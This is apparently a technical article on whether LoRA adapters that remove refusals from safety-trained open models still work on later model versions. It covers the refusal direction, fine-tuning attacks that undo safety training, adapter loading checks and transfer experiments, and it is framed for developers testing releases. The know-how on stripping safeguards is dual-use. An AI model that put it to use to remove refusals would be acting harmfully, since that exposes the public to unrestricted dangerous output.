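# How well refusal-removing LoRA adapters carry over to other versions of an open model

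## LoRA adapters, refusal training and model releases

A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes for a large language model. Its maker trains it on one checkpoint, a saved set of the model's weights, and anyone who has that checkpoint can apply the changes to alter the model's behavior, for instance to make it write better legal summaries. Refusal-removing adapters make a safety-trained model stop refusing harmful requests, which their users often call uncensoring. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, sometimes publish a new version within months of the last, so there are soon newer models that an adapter was not trained on. Few researchers have directly measured how well refusal-removing adapters work on those newer models. Most of the relevant experiments moved ordinary task adapters from one model to another or examined how models represent refusal internally,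 so they provide only indirect evidence about uncensoring.

### What the file contains

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of numbers, its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning continues the training on new examples and changes all of them, so the result takes up as much space as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), proposed a cheaper route: freeze the original weights and learn only a correction of a restricted form. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

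W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two add entry by entry. (In practice a constant factor scales BA; it can count as part of B.) Training begins with B at zero, so that the adapter does nothing at first, and then adjusts only A and B. For an input vector x, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx.

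A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 4,096 as the width of the 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family. Hu and colleagues reduced an adapted copy of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using a rank of 4 and correcting only two kinds of matrix. The saving depends on their hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", and in their experiments a rank of one or two could be enough.

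The file does not include W. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the documentation for a common set of adapter tools, an adapter checkpoint holds the adapter's weights and a configuration file that names the base model to load. A user can keep adapters separate from the base model and switch them on and off, or merge an adapter by computing W + BA once and saving the sum as a full model.

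An adapter's source model is the checkpoint on which its maker trained it, and a target model is a checkpoint to which someone moves it. Suppose the target's matrix is W + D, where D is everything that changed between the two. Direct reuse adds the old adapter unchanged, giving W + D + BA, which is possible whenever the shapes match. But training chose B and A to produce a certain behaviour together with W, on the internal vectors from the source model's earlier layers, and changes in those layers alter the vectors. If D is small or acts mostly on unrelated inputs, BA may have much the same effect as before, but if D is large, the effect has to be tested by experiment. Re-targeting means converting or retraining the adapter so that it works on the target.

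### Base models, instruct models and later versions

The size of D depends on how the target relates to the source, and the Llama 3 family includes most of the possible relations. Meta trained these models in two stages. Pretraining taught them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text, using 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest model. Post-training, which covers all later training, taught them to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Meta used several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, and of direct preference optimisation, where it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better. Other developers also use reinforcement learning. Meta released both the base model, from before post-training, and the instruct model, from after it. In older families, the instruct model is called the chat model.

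| Checkpoint | Date | Relation to Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | its base model |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 | a point release |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | later in 2024 | same family, different sizes |
| Retrained or merged copies by others | any time | derivatives |

A point release keeps most of the architecture and changes the weights. Llama 3.1 8B has about as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta added support for several languages and much longer inputs, and the instruct version gained the use of external tools. Version numbers are at best a rough guide to how much changes between releases. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of needless refusals, counts Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.2 as four generations of one family, but its Llama 3.2 models have 1 and 3 billion parameters, so an adapter for the 8B model doesn't fit their matrices. Between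 Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta also replaced the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

A derivative is a fine-tune or merge that someone else made from a released checkpoint. Some are community chat models, and others come from safety researchers. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), a benchmark of how well open models keep their safeguards under modification, included five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that research groups had altered to make the refusals harder to remove.

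### How refusals get in, and how they come out

Meta describes its safety training in unusual detail. The team collected adversarial prompts, which the model should decline, and borderline prompts, which resemble them but deserve a helpful answer, and used both in supervised fine-tuning and then in preference training. To guide the work, the team measured how often the model gave an answer that broke the safety policy (the violation rate) and how often it declined a harmless request (the false refusal rate). The 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety. Meta also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals and required new safety data to follow it.

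A model can learn to refuse from little data. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training on 256 safety examples whose answers contained only a statement of refusal cut compliance to 3% on one set of harmful prompts and 2% on another. However, the same model answered fewer than half of the harmless prompts that merely look harmful, and with 1,024 examples it answered only about a quarter. When the examples gave a reason instead of the bare statement, compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 6% or below, and the model still answered 60 to 75% of the harmless lookalikes. Two releases with nearly identical refusal rates on harmful prompts may therefore have learned to refuse in quite different ways, and an adapter that undoes one way of refusing may not undo the other.

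Refusal seems to have a fairly simple representation inside a model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared chat models' average internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The refusal direction is the direction of the difference between the two averages. In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful prompts, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga. An equivalent change to the weights has rank one, the smallest rank a LoRA adapter can have, which helps explain how such a small file can have such a large effect. Arditi and colleagues picked the direction with heuristics, call the paper an existence proof, and acknowledge that the direction may represent "harm"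 or "danger" more than refusal itself. Whether a base model already has such a direction before any refusal training is a separate question, which matters for moving adapters between base and instruct models.

It has been common knowledge since 2023 that fine-tuning can undo refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on small sets of harmful examples, gave each model 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to about 80% for the Llama model and from 1.8% to about 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on a popular instruction dataset with no harmful intent also weakened refusals, though less, raising the Llama model's share from 0.3% to 16.1%. Those Llama runs changed all the weights. *LoRA Fine-tuning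 Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reported the same outcome with adapters on models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which almost always refused before fine-tuning and rarely did afterwards. Hossain and colleagues have since confirmed the weakness in all 21 open-weight models they tested.

### Three questions inside "does it still work?"

All those results concern models that someone modified directly. When someone applies an adapter to another model, "it works" can mean any of three things, and people who share reports about adapters tend not to say which.

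The adapter's layer names and matrix shapes must fit the target model's for the file to load, and a mismatch normally stops the software with an error. A successful load shows only that the adapter could be added to the model.

Researchers usually measure whether an adapter removes refusals by the refusal rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model declines, as scored by a stated judge. The judge needs to be stated because different judges measure different things. Arditi and colleagues used two: a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a classifier that decides whether the answer is harmful. The phrase search counts a nonsensical answer as a non-refusal if it contains none of the phrases. The refusal rate also depends on test conditions. For one altered Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the share of harmful requests that got past refusal was 22.6% with the developer's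 default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 79.9% without it.

A transfer test should report the target model's refusal rate without the adapter alongside its rate with it, because some models rarely refuse to begin with. Hossain and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 for how far they comply with a harmful request and how specific and convincing they are, and Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 0.64 without any tampering. An adapter moved to a model like that would look successful after changing very little. The same problem can arise with derivatives, since Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

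A low refusal rate overstates the danger of a model that has also lost much of its knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues tuned their modifications of Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, only for harmful answers, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted only modifications that lowered a model's score by no more than a tenth of its original value. Every model in the study still had at least one highly effective attack within that limit, so the damage is avoidable. Arditi and colleagues likewise found that most of their altered models scored within the margin of error of the originals on standard tests. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where scores fell consistently.

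Those capability figures come from changes fitted to the model under test. An adapter reused directly on another version lacks that fit, because BA was tuned to W and is now added to W + D, so there is more reason to check for damage after a transfer than before it. Refusals and capability can also fall together, in which case a phrase search will make the transfer look successful.

### What a developer does with the answer

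The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from an open model, and treats highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. Removing refusals takes some skill the first time, but using a ready-made adapter takes almost none because someone else has done the training. If adapters for the previous version work on a new release when reused directly, everyone who kept one has an uncensored copy of the new model on the day it comes out. The developer can check for this before release by attaching the adapters already in circulation and measuring both refusals and capability. Hossain and colleagues note that safety evaluations often cover only the original model as its developer aligned it, and such an evaluation would miss the problem.

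If old adapters fail on the new release, the developer has only delayed the removal of refusals and made it more work. Anyone determined can re-target the adapter or train a fresh one, and the *TamperBench* results give little reason to expect that effort to fail. The delay may still be worth having if it is long or if few people can do the work, but it is a poor basis for releasing a capability that would be dangerous without refusals.

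A company that serves a model through its own interface can screen fine-tuning data or repair the model afterwards. With open weights, as Hossain and colleagues point out, others copy and adapt the model without oversight, so any resistance to modification has to be in the weights at release. That leaves the developer roughly two options. It can use refusal training that holds up better under modification, or it can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model so that an adapter that removes the refusals exposes less.

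## When an old adapter loads on a new model

An old adapter can remove refusals from a new model only if it attaches to that model, which depends on the names and shapes of the model's weight matrices. Developers publish most of these details in a short configuration file, so the outcome is often predictable without running anything. Refusal-removing adapters load in the same way as other LoRA adapters.

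### What the loading software checks

PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) is Hugging Face's adapter library. Normally, Hugging Face's software loads the source model named in the adapter's configuration file and attaches the adapter to it. To use the adapter on a different model, a user loads that model first and attaches the adapter directly. The format doesn't prevent this. The minimum configuration in Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* has two entries, the adapter type and the list of modules the adapter applies to. Including the source model's name is only recommended, mainly to help other people, and the entry for the model's exact revision is empty in the examples.

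Apple's system is stricter. Its documentation ties each adapter to one version of its on-device model, according to *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of how personal adapters survive model upgrades on phones. Servers for open models seem to be looser. *The Adapter Compatibility Cliff*, a blog essay on tianpan.co and so only weak evidence, says that the serving program vLLM checks an adapter's rank but not the full identity of the base model.

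PEFT uses module names to place an adapter's weights in a model. The adapter's configuration lists target modules by short names such as "query" and "value", and PEFT creates a new pair of A and B matrices in every module of the target model with a matching name. It then fills these matrices from the weights file, where each matrix has a longer name that gives its full location. For BERT, an older language model, a name containing `encoder.layer.0.attention.self.query.lora_A` identifies the A matrix for the query module in layer 0.

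When names don't match, the file may hold a matrix with no counterpart in the target, or a new pair of A and B matrices in the target may receive nothing from the file. PEFT ignores the leftover matrix and leaves the unfilled pair at its starting values. B starts at zero, so that module behaves as if it had no adapter. Users now get a warning in either case, but Hugging Face's Transformers library warned only about leftover matrices until the change recorded in *Add warning for missing key in LoRA adapter*.

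If even one stored matrix has the right name but the wrong dimensions, such as a value matrix with too many rows, PEFT stops the whole load with a size-mismatch error. But if none of the stored names match the new model, the adapter can load with a warning and do nothing. How visible a failure is therefore has little to do with how badly the adapter fits.

The same file can also fail in one program and load in another. PEFT has a faster method for swapping adapters in a running model, but Hugging Face's *Hotswapping adapters* warns that it raises an error if the new adapter targets layers that the old one did not. torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, raises an error when the file lacks LoRA parameters that the model expects, but only if the user supplies the list of names to check.

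Ignored weights are the most misleading outcome for a developer testing a new release against old adapters. The refusal rate is the same with or without the adapter, so the developer may conclude that the new model resists the adapter when the software never applied it. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* asks people who report bad results to say whether the model performs as it did before fine-tuning, at a random level, or only slightly worse than expected. Similarly, in a transfer test, an unchanged refusal rate is a reason to suspect ignored weights, while a rate between those expected with no adapter and with a fully working one suggests that the adapter attached and carried over in part. An unchanged rate can also come from loading a trained adapter with the function meant for creating a new one, which Hugging Face calls a common mistake. Running the adapter on its source model with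 the same code would expose that mistake.

A mismatch in names also gives no lasting protection. Hugging Face describes how to convert adapters from other formats, which mostly means matching up names, and says the mapping is "not overly complicated" in common cases. If an adapter fails to load only because of its names, developers should expect somebody to get it working soon.

### Changes inside the network

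Most LoRA adapters adjust matrices inside the model's layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which a token's vector draws on the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each vector on its own. The attention part uses matrices called the query, key, value and output projections. In Llama 3 8B, every vector passed between layers has 4,096 entries, the model's hidden width. The query projection maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096, and the key and value projections each map 4,096 to 1,024. At rank 16, an adapter for the value projection has a 16 by 4,096 matrix A and a 1,024 by 16 matrix B.

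**Hidden width.** Each of these projections reads or writes vectors of the hidden width, so if the width changes, no pair of matrices in the adapter fits, and the adapter has to be converted or retrained. Equal widths do not guarantee a fit. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B both have a width of 2,560 but differ in almost everything else that matters for loading.

**Attention type.** Attention runs many comparisons in parallel, each in its own "head". In Llama 2 7B every head had its own keys and values, whereas in Llama 3 8B the 32 query heads share 8 sets of them. The essay on tianpan.co uses the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as its main example and says that an adapter for the query and value projections has the wrong shapes for Llama 3. For the 7B and 8B models, this is true only of the value projection, which shrank from 4,096 rows to 1,024. That mismatch is enough to stop the load. The query projection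 stayed at 4,096 by 4,096, so an adapter for the query projections alone would have loaded, even though Llama 3 was pretrained separately with a new tokenizer.

Microsoft's Phi models combine the query, key and value projections in one fused matrix. Phi-4-mini has the same hidden width as Phi-3.5-mini, but Microsoft reorganized the attention heads, so the fused matrix changed shape. Chen and colleagues found that the attention-output projection and both feed-forward projections still fit. When they copied only those parts of the adapter, 107 of the new model's 2,555 answers changed, so even a partial load that succeeds may have almost no effect.

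The Qwen3.5 models go further and replace three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that keeps a running summary of the text, whereas ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. These layers do not have the same query, key and value projections, and Chen and colleagues attached their new adapters to the layers' input, gate and output projections. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models, describes Qwen3.5-4B as eight repeats of three DeltaNet layers followed by one gated attention layer, so old corrections to the attention projections have at most 8 of its 32 layers to attach to. However, the feed-forward projections keep their shape in the smaller step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B.

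**Number of layers.** Every stored name includes the layer number, so PEFT pairs layer 20 of the old model with layer 20 of the new one. If the new model has fewer layers, PEFT ignores the adapter's weights for the missing ones. If it has more, the extra layers run unmodified. Neither mismatch necessarily raises an error. The pairing is doubtful anyway, because layer 20 is just past the middle of a 36-layer model but nearly two thirds of the way through a 32-layer one. A developer who changes the number of layers has usually pretrained a new model, and its layers may divide the computation differently.

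**Renamed modules.** Two programs can give the same matrix different names. The example configuration in NVIDIA's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)* targets one fused module for query, key and value and two separately named feed-forward modules, so an adapter that lists a separate query module has no matching module there. A rename higher up is harder to notice. If a new version of the software puts the layers under a different heading, the short module names still match and PEFT creates the pairs, but none of the full names in the file match, so every pair stays at zero. The same can happen when a developer adds a vision encoder, as Qwen did in Qwen3.5, if the software wraps the language model in a larger one and this adds a prefix to the layer names.

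### Vocabulary, token ids and chat template

A tokenizer has a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary. Only two matrices in a language model have a dimension equal to the size of the vocabulary. The embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of the hidden width, and the output layer turns the final vector into a score for every token. The layers in between work on vectors, so their projections, and the A and B matrices that an adapter adds to them, have the same shapes whether the vocabulary has 32,000 entries or 200,000. The vocabulary of the Phi models grew sixfold, but the old adapter failed to fit because of the fused projection, not the larger vocabulary.

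An adapter loses this independence if it also stores one of the two vocabulary-sized matrices. PEFT lets users train chosen layers in full alongside the LoRA matrices and saves those layers whole. People often train layers this way after adding tokens for a new language. *Size Mismatch error for LLM checkpoint of PEFT model*, a short forum post, describes adding tokens to Llama 3.1 8B, enlarging its embeddings to match, and then getting a size error when loading the resulting checkpoint. In a similar case, the file held 33,004 embedding rows and the freshly loaded model had 32,000.

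An adapter file of a gigabyte or more probably contains an embedding or output layer, although a very high rank can also make a file that large. In Llama 3 8B, each of these layers is a matrix of 128,256 × 4,096 numbers, about 525 million, which take up roughly a gigabyte at 16-bit precision. The rank-16 adapters that Chen and colleagues trained on every projection of Qwen3-1.7B took up 35 megabytes.

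If the sizes do match, a stored layer loads but replaces the target's own, whereas PEFT adds BA to the target's existing weights. The output layers of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 128,256 rows, so an adapter that includes the old output layer would load on the newer model and replace the layer Meta trained for it.

Two models can have the same vocabulary size but different token ids. Qwen describes the figure of 248,320 for Qwen3.5-4B as padded, meaning that the embedding matrix has spare rows, and a developer can assign tokens to those rows without changing the total. New ids alone do not harm an adapter on internal projections, because the target model's embedding matrix converts them to vectors before the adapter receives anything. But a new tokenizer splits the same sentence in different places, so the adapter receives sequences of vectors unlike those it was trained on. A worse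 problem arises if the user runs the new model with the old tokenizer, perhaps because a copy came with the adapter. The ids then select the wrong rows, and the model receives scrambled text.

The chat template is the fixed pattern of markers that software places around each message to show who is speaking. It is stored in neither the adapter's matrices nor the model's, so an adapter can load normally even if the template has changed. The template may matter more for refusals than for most tasks. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from activations at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, and an adapter trained with one set of closing markers could well act differently with another. The template may also insert a default system prompt, and the altered Llama 2 model mentioned earlier refused far more often with one. Newer models also differ in whether they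 write out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3-4B can do so in a separate block, but Qwen says the later Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 never does.

### Seven release steps compared

The table gives published details for seven steps between releases. Its last column covers adapters that correct only internal projections. In that column, the entry for the Qwen3-4B refresh is what Chen and colleagues saw when they loaded an old adapter, and the other entries follow from the names and shapes.

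| Step | Layers | Vocabulary size | Other changes | Does the old adapter load? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 28 to 24, of which 18 linear attention | 151,936 to 248,320 | new kinds of projection | no |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 36 to 32, of which 24 linear attention | 151,936 to 248,320 | new kinds of projection | no |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 32, unchanged | 32,064 to 200,064 | attention heads reorganized | no, shape error |
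| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 36, unchanged | 151,936, unchanged | weights, position encoding | yes |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32, unchanged | 128,256, unchanged | weights, position encoding | yes |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 32, unchanged | 32,000, unchanged | weights, position encoding, attention window | yes |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 to v0.3 | 32, unchanged | 32,000 to 32,768 | weights, tokenizer version, function calling | yes |

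In three of the four steps where the adapter loads, the developer also changed the position encoding, which tells the model the order of the tokens. These models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key vector by an angle that depends on the token's position. Position encoding has no weight matrix, so the loading software has no name or shape to check. Llama 3.1 added a scaling rule to the angles and raised the maximum input from 8,192 tokens to 131,072. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running open models, had to write new code for the rule, and llama.cpp's *llama : add support for llama 3.1 rope scaling factors* reports better results on inputs above 8,192 tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that the Qwen3-4B refresh also changed the position encoding, although the layers and vocabulary stayed the same. This alters the activations that the old adapter was trained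 on.

According to Mistral AI's *Model weights*, the constant that sets the rotation angles in the position encoding rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000 between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct. The company also removed the sliding window, which had limited each token to a fixed span of recent text. An adapter trained on version 0.1 has the right matrix shapes for version 0.2, but the attention it modifies works differently.

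The change to version 0.3 looks like the smallest in the table. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* lists a larger vocabulary as the base model's only change from version 0.2. If that is complete, an adapter for the base model should carry over almost perfectly, provided it stores no embeddings or output layer. The description doesn't cover the instruct model, which also gained function calling and a new tokenizer version, so its post-training probably differed. Mistral is a poor family for studying refusal removal because the company says it did not tune these models for safety.

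An adapter rarely has trouble loading on models derived from the same release. The model card for Mistral-7B-v0.3 lists 377 fine-tunes and 5 merges, and such models normally keep the names and shapes of their parent's weights. Models with added tokens are the exception, but they cause an error only if the adapter stores an embedding or output layer. The card also lists 85 quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision. An adapter can load on these too, because Hugging Face's software can load a model in 8-bit or 4-bit form and then attach the adapter.

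A successful load is very weak evidence that two models are related. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 come from different companies and have different tokenizers, but their published configurations both give 32 layers, a hidden width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336, 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values. Hugging Face's software also uses the same names for their projections. An adapter made for one should therefore load on the other without error, though there is no reason to expect it to be useful. Even between closely related models, a clean load is little assurance that an adapter will work well. The old film-tagging adapters loaded unchanged on the Qwen3-4B refresh and gave worse results for 18 of the 19 users.

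## How ordinary adapters perform after the base model's weights change

If a developer trains a model further without changing its architecture, an old adapter usually still attaches without error, but it may lose some of its effect. Several groups have measured this loss with ordinary adapters that classify text, solve math problems, write code or tag films. The results range from no loss to a drop of more than half in test score. None of these adapters involved refusals, but the same arithmetic determines the outcome for every LoRA adapter.

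### Why a matching shape is not enough

In the source model, an adapted layer outputs Wx + BAx. In the target model, the matrix is W + D, and the same text produces a different input x′ because earlier layers have also changed. The layer therefore outputs (W + D)x′ + BAx′. The adapter's term, BAx′, does not contain D, so if the developer had changed only this matrix, x′ would equal x and the adapter would add exactly what it added before. The adapter's effect changes because earlier layers now give it different inputs and later layers process its output differently.

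The loss is easy to calculate for an adapter of rank one. A has a single row, a, and B a single column, b, so the correction is b multiplied by the dot product a · x, which measures how far x points along a. Suppose a has length 1 and a film-tagging adapter has learned to detect gloomy descriptions, which the source model represents as a vector of length 10 pointing along a. Then a · x is 10 and the layer adds 10b.

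Suppose further training rotates the model's direction for gloominess by 30 degrees. The dot product becomes 10 × cos 30°, or about 8.7, so 87% of the adapter's effect remains. At 60 degrees, half remains. At 90 degrees, the adapter has no effect, even though its file is unchanged and loads without error. Past 90 degrees, the dot product becomes negative, and the adapter pushes gloomy films away from the tag it used to favor.

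The cosine falls slowly at first, so a modest update may do an adapter almost no harm. A 10-degree turn reduces the effect by 1.5%, and a 20-degree turn reduces it by 6%. Between models with no common ancestry, an adapter keeps only one or two percent of its effect, with an arbitrary sign, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of around 1/64. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider copying adapters between such models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, infeasible because each began from different random weights.

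The adapter can also misfire, because some other feature may have turned toward a. If the target model represents slow-paced films partly along a, the adapter will push those films toward the gloomy tag as well. This is worse than a weakened adapter, which makes the model behave more like one with no adapter. Misfiring causes mistakes that neither the old model with the adapter nor the new model without it would have made.

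The adapter's push along b is useful only if later layers respond to that direction. If the direction they respond to has also turned by 30 degrees, the surviving share is 0.87 × 0.87, or about 75%. Real adapters have more than one row in A and modify matrices in many layers, so these losses can compound or partly cancel. Test scores also don't fall in proportion to the lost effect. A model picks its highest-scoring answer, so losing 13% of the adapter's effect may change the answer only if it previously won by a narrow margin.

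Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *GRAFT* that the activations an adapter responds to "belong to the backbone rather than to the adapter". Their example is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its sibling Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which Qwen trained further to handle images. A layer's query, key and value projections all receive the same input vector, so one shift in that vector disturbs an adapter in three places. Dinh and colleagues also argue against judging compatibility by comparing weights, because a difference in weights shows where two models have diverged but does not directly estimate how a feature in one corresponds to a feature in the other. Estimating that requires running the same text through both models and comparing the vectors that arrive at each matrix. They did this to convert adapters, which they then trained further on the target model, so their scores don't show how an unconverted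 adapter would have done.

### The case for direct reuse

Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PORTLLM*, made the case for direct reuse. They had in mind users such as hospitals and banks, who may fine-tune a model once and find, when the provider updates it, that they no longer have access to the training data. Write B′A′ for the adapter that such a user would get by retraining on the updated model. Then

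W + D + B′A′ = (W + D + BA) + (B′A′ − BA)

The left side is the retrained model. On the right, the first bracket is direct reuse, and the second is the difference between the new adapter and the old one. According to Khan and colleagues' lemma, this difference is negligible compared with the first bracket.

Their proof measures size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It can also be computed from the matrix's singular values, the strengths of its separate directions. An adapter has about ten singular values, and they estimate that a full weight matrix has around a hundred. They assume a pessimistic case, in which the old and new adapters point in exactly opposite directions, and conclude that the ratio of the squared norms is at most (r₂/r₀) × ν, where r₂ is the rank of the new adapter, r₀ is the rank of the weight matrix, and ν is a constant that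 depends on the singular values. They also measured the two brackets on four tasks. The first had a norm of about 16.8, and the leftover had norms from 0.09 to 0.21, 79 to 194 times smaller.

The bound is weaker than it looks, because ν has the smallest singular values of the full matrix in its denominator. If those are near zero, ν is huge and the bound permits a large leftover. (The measurements have a blemish as well. For one task, the paraphrase test MRPC, the leftover has a Frobenius norm of 0.13 and a largest singular value of 0.14, although for any one matrix the first can never be smaller than the second.)

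A more serious problem is that the lemma compares the leftover with the base model's weights, and every adapter is small next to the weights it corrects. If the user added no adapter at all, the leftover would be the whole retrained adapter, B′A′, which also has low rank, so the same argument would make it negligible too. Yet in Khan and colleagues' experiments, adding a retrained adapter more than doubled the share of problems the updated Mistral-7B solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 15.16% to 34.95%.

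The leftover should be measured relative to the adapter itself, as ‖B′A′ − BA‖ divided by ‖B′A′‖. This ratio is 0 if the two adapters are identical, about 1.41 if they have equal norms and nothing in common, and 2 if they are exact opposites. Khan and colleagues do not report the adapters' norms, so their figures don't show how similar the adapters are. A leftover of 0.21 could come from two unrelated adapters of norm 0.15 or from two nearly identical adapters of norm 2. Even this ratio could mislead, because different matrices can produce the same behavior on the inputs that matter. The lemma therefore gives little reason to expect direct reuse to work, and the case for it depends on the experiments.

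Ordinary task adapters worked well on an updated model in tests by Khan and colleagues. They simulated a provider's update by using a rank-64 LoRA to train Mistral-7B further on OpenOrca, a collection of reasoning answers generated with GPT models. They then took rank-8 task adapters trained on the original Mistral-7B and added them unchanged to the updated model. On GSM8K, the old adapter raised the updated model's score from 15.16% to 41.32%, compared with 34.95% for the retrained adapter. On the six other tests, which covered reading comprehension, sentiment, paraphrase, inference and commonsense, the old and retrained adapters scored within about a point of each other.

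The GSM8K result is weak evidence that old adapters beat new ones. Khan and colleagues trained the GSM8K adapters for only one pass through the data. The adapter scored 34.04% on the original model, and one retrained on the updated model scored less than a percentage point higher, even though the update had more than doubled the base model's score without an adapter. The retrained adapter would probably have scored higher with longer training.

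Other variations support the main finding. With adapter ranks from 2 to 32, the transferred adapter scored at most 1.7 points below its result on the source model in three tests. In a comparison of Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models, the largest drop was four points, for Llama 2 on a small inference test. Khan and colleagues also checked an update that changed all of Mistral-7B's weights, again with OpenOrca. The updated model scored 41.24% on GSM8K with the old adapter and 20.55% without it. On the other tests, the old adapter lost at most 2.8 points compared with the original model. They did not retrain adapters on the updated version.

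Khan and colleagues also updated Mistral-7B four times in a row with different datasets. Scores on the sentiment test stayed above 96% throughout, while scores on the harder tests held steady for three rounds and then fell. After the fourth update, the score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, was 80.19%, compared with 85.95% on the original model, and GSM8K had fallen from a high of 42.15% to 31.77%. The fourth update also lowered the model's WinoGrande score without the adapter by 2.6 points, so the adapter doesn't account for all of the drop on that test.

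### Where old adapters lose ground

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B and found a clearer drop in performance. They continued the model's pretraining in four rounds of 6,000 training steps each, on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles. After each round they attached an adapter they had trained on the original model for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. With the adapter, all four updated models scored lower than the original had with it, but higher than they did without it.

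The second finding is a comparison with a weak baseline. Without an adapter, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.2% on this test, about the same as guessing among four options. Xu and colleagues' retrained adapters reached around 80% on updated versions of the model, so the original model could probably answer many of the questions but failed to do so in the form the test required. An adapter that carried over little more than the answer format could therefore outscore the model without an adapter.

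Among the four updated models, the one that had been through all the rounds of further training did best with the old adapter, so the losses did not simply grow with more training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the news articles used in the last round resemble the original pretraining data more than the other three sources do. If so, a later update can bring activations back toward those the adapter was trained on, and the number of updates since the source model is a poor guide to compatibility.

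The same paper contains a much worse result that is easy to mistake for direct reuse. Xu and colleagues' own method builds a starting point for retraining by mixing two ingredients, the old adapter and a compressed copy of the update D, with weights β and α:

α × (compressed D) + β × BA

With α = 1 and β = 1, the paper reports only 52.4% on MMLU and 35.6% on 20News, which asks a model to sort documents into 20 topics. It calls this setting naive summation, and its discussion describes naive transfer as combining the two changes "with fixed unit weights". According to the paper's equations and algorithm, the combined changes are added to the updated model, which already contains the update D, so this setting applies D roughly twice. It would be direct reuse if the changes were added to the old model instead. On the updated model, direct reuse corresponds to α = 0 and β = 1, so the 52.4% does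 not measure it.

The old adapter worked best at almost double strength on both tests (the best β was 1.8 for MMLU and 1.9 for 20News). This is what one would expect if activations had changed direction and only part of the adapter's effect survived. It would also happen if the adapter had been too weak to begin with. Xu and colleagues do not report the best β for the original model, which would separate the two explanations.

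Both groups simulated their updates, whereas Gu and colleagues used versions that developers had released. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2-7B and InternLM2-7B and moved them to Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM2.5-7B. GSM8K accuracy fell from 80.97% to 40.03% for Qwen and from 74.37% to 39.50% for InternLM. Adapters retrained on the new versions scored 84.91% and 79.61%, so the new models were better at the task and the drop came from reusing the old adapters.

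In code generation, by contrast, the old adapters scored higher on the new models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the Qwen adapter scored 62.80% on the model it was trained on and 75.61% on the new one, about the same as the retrained adapter's 75.00%. InternLM's score rose from 47.56% to 59.76%. These gains are hard to credit to the adapters, because Gu and colleagues do not give scores for the new models without one. Qwen2.5 may be better at programming than Qwen2, and the old adapter may have had little effect.

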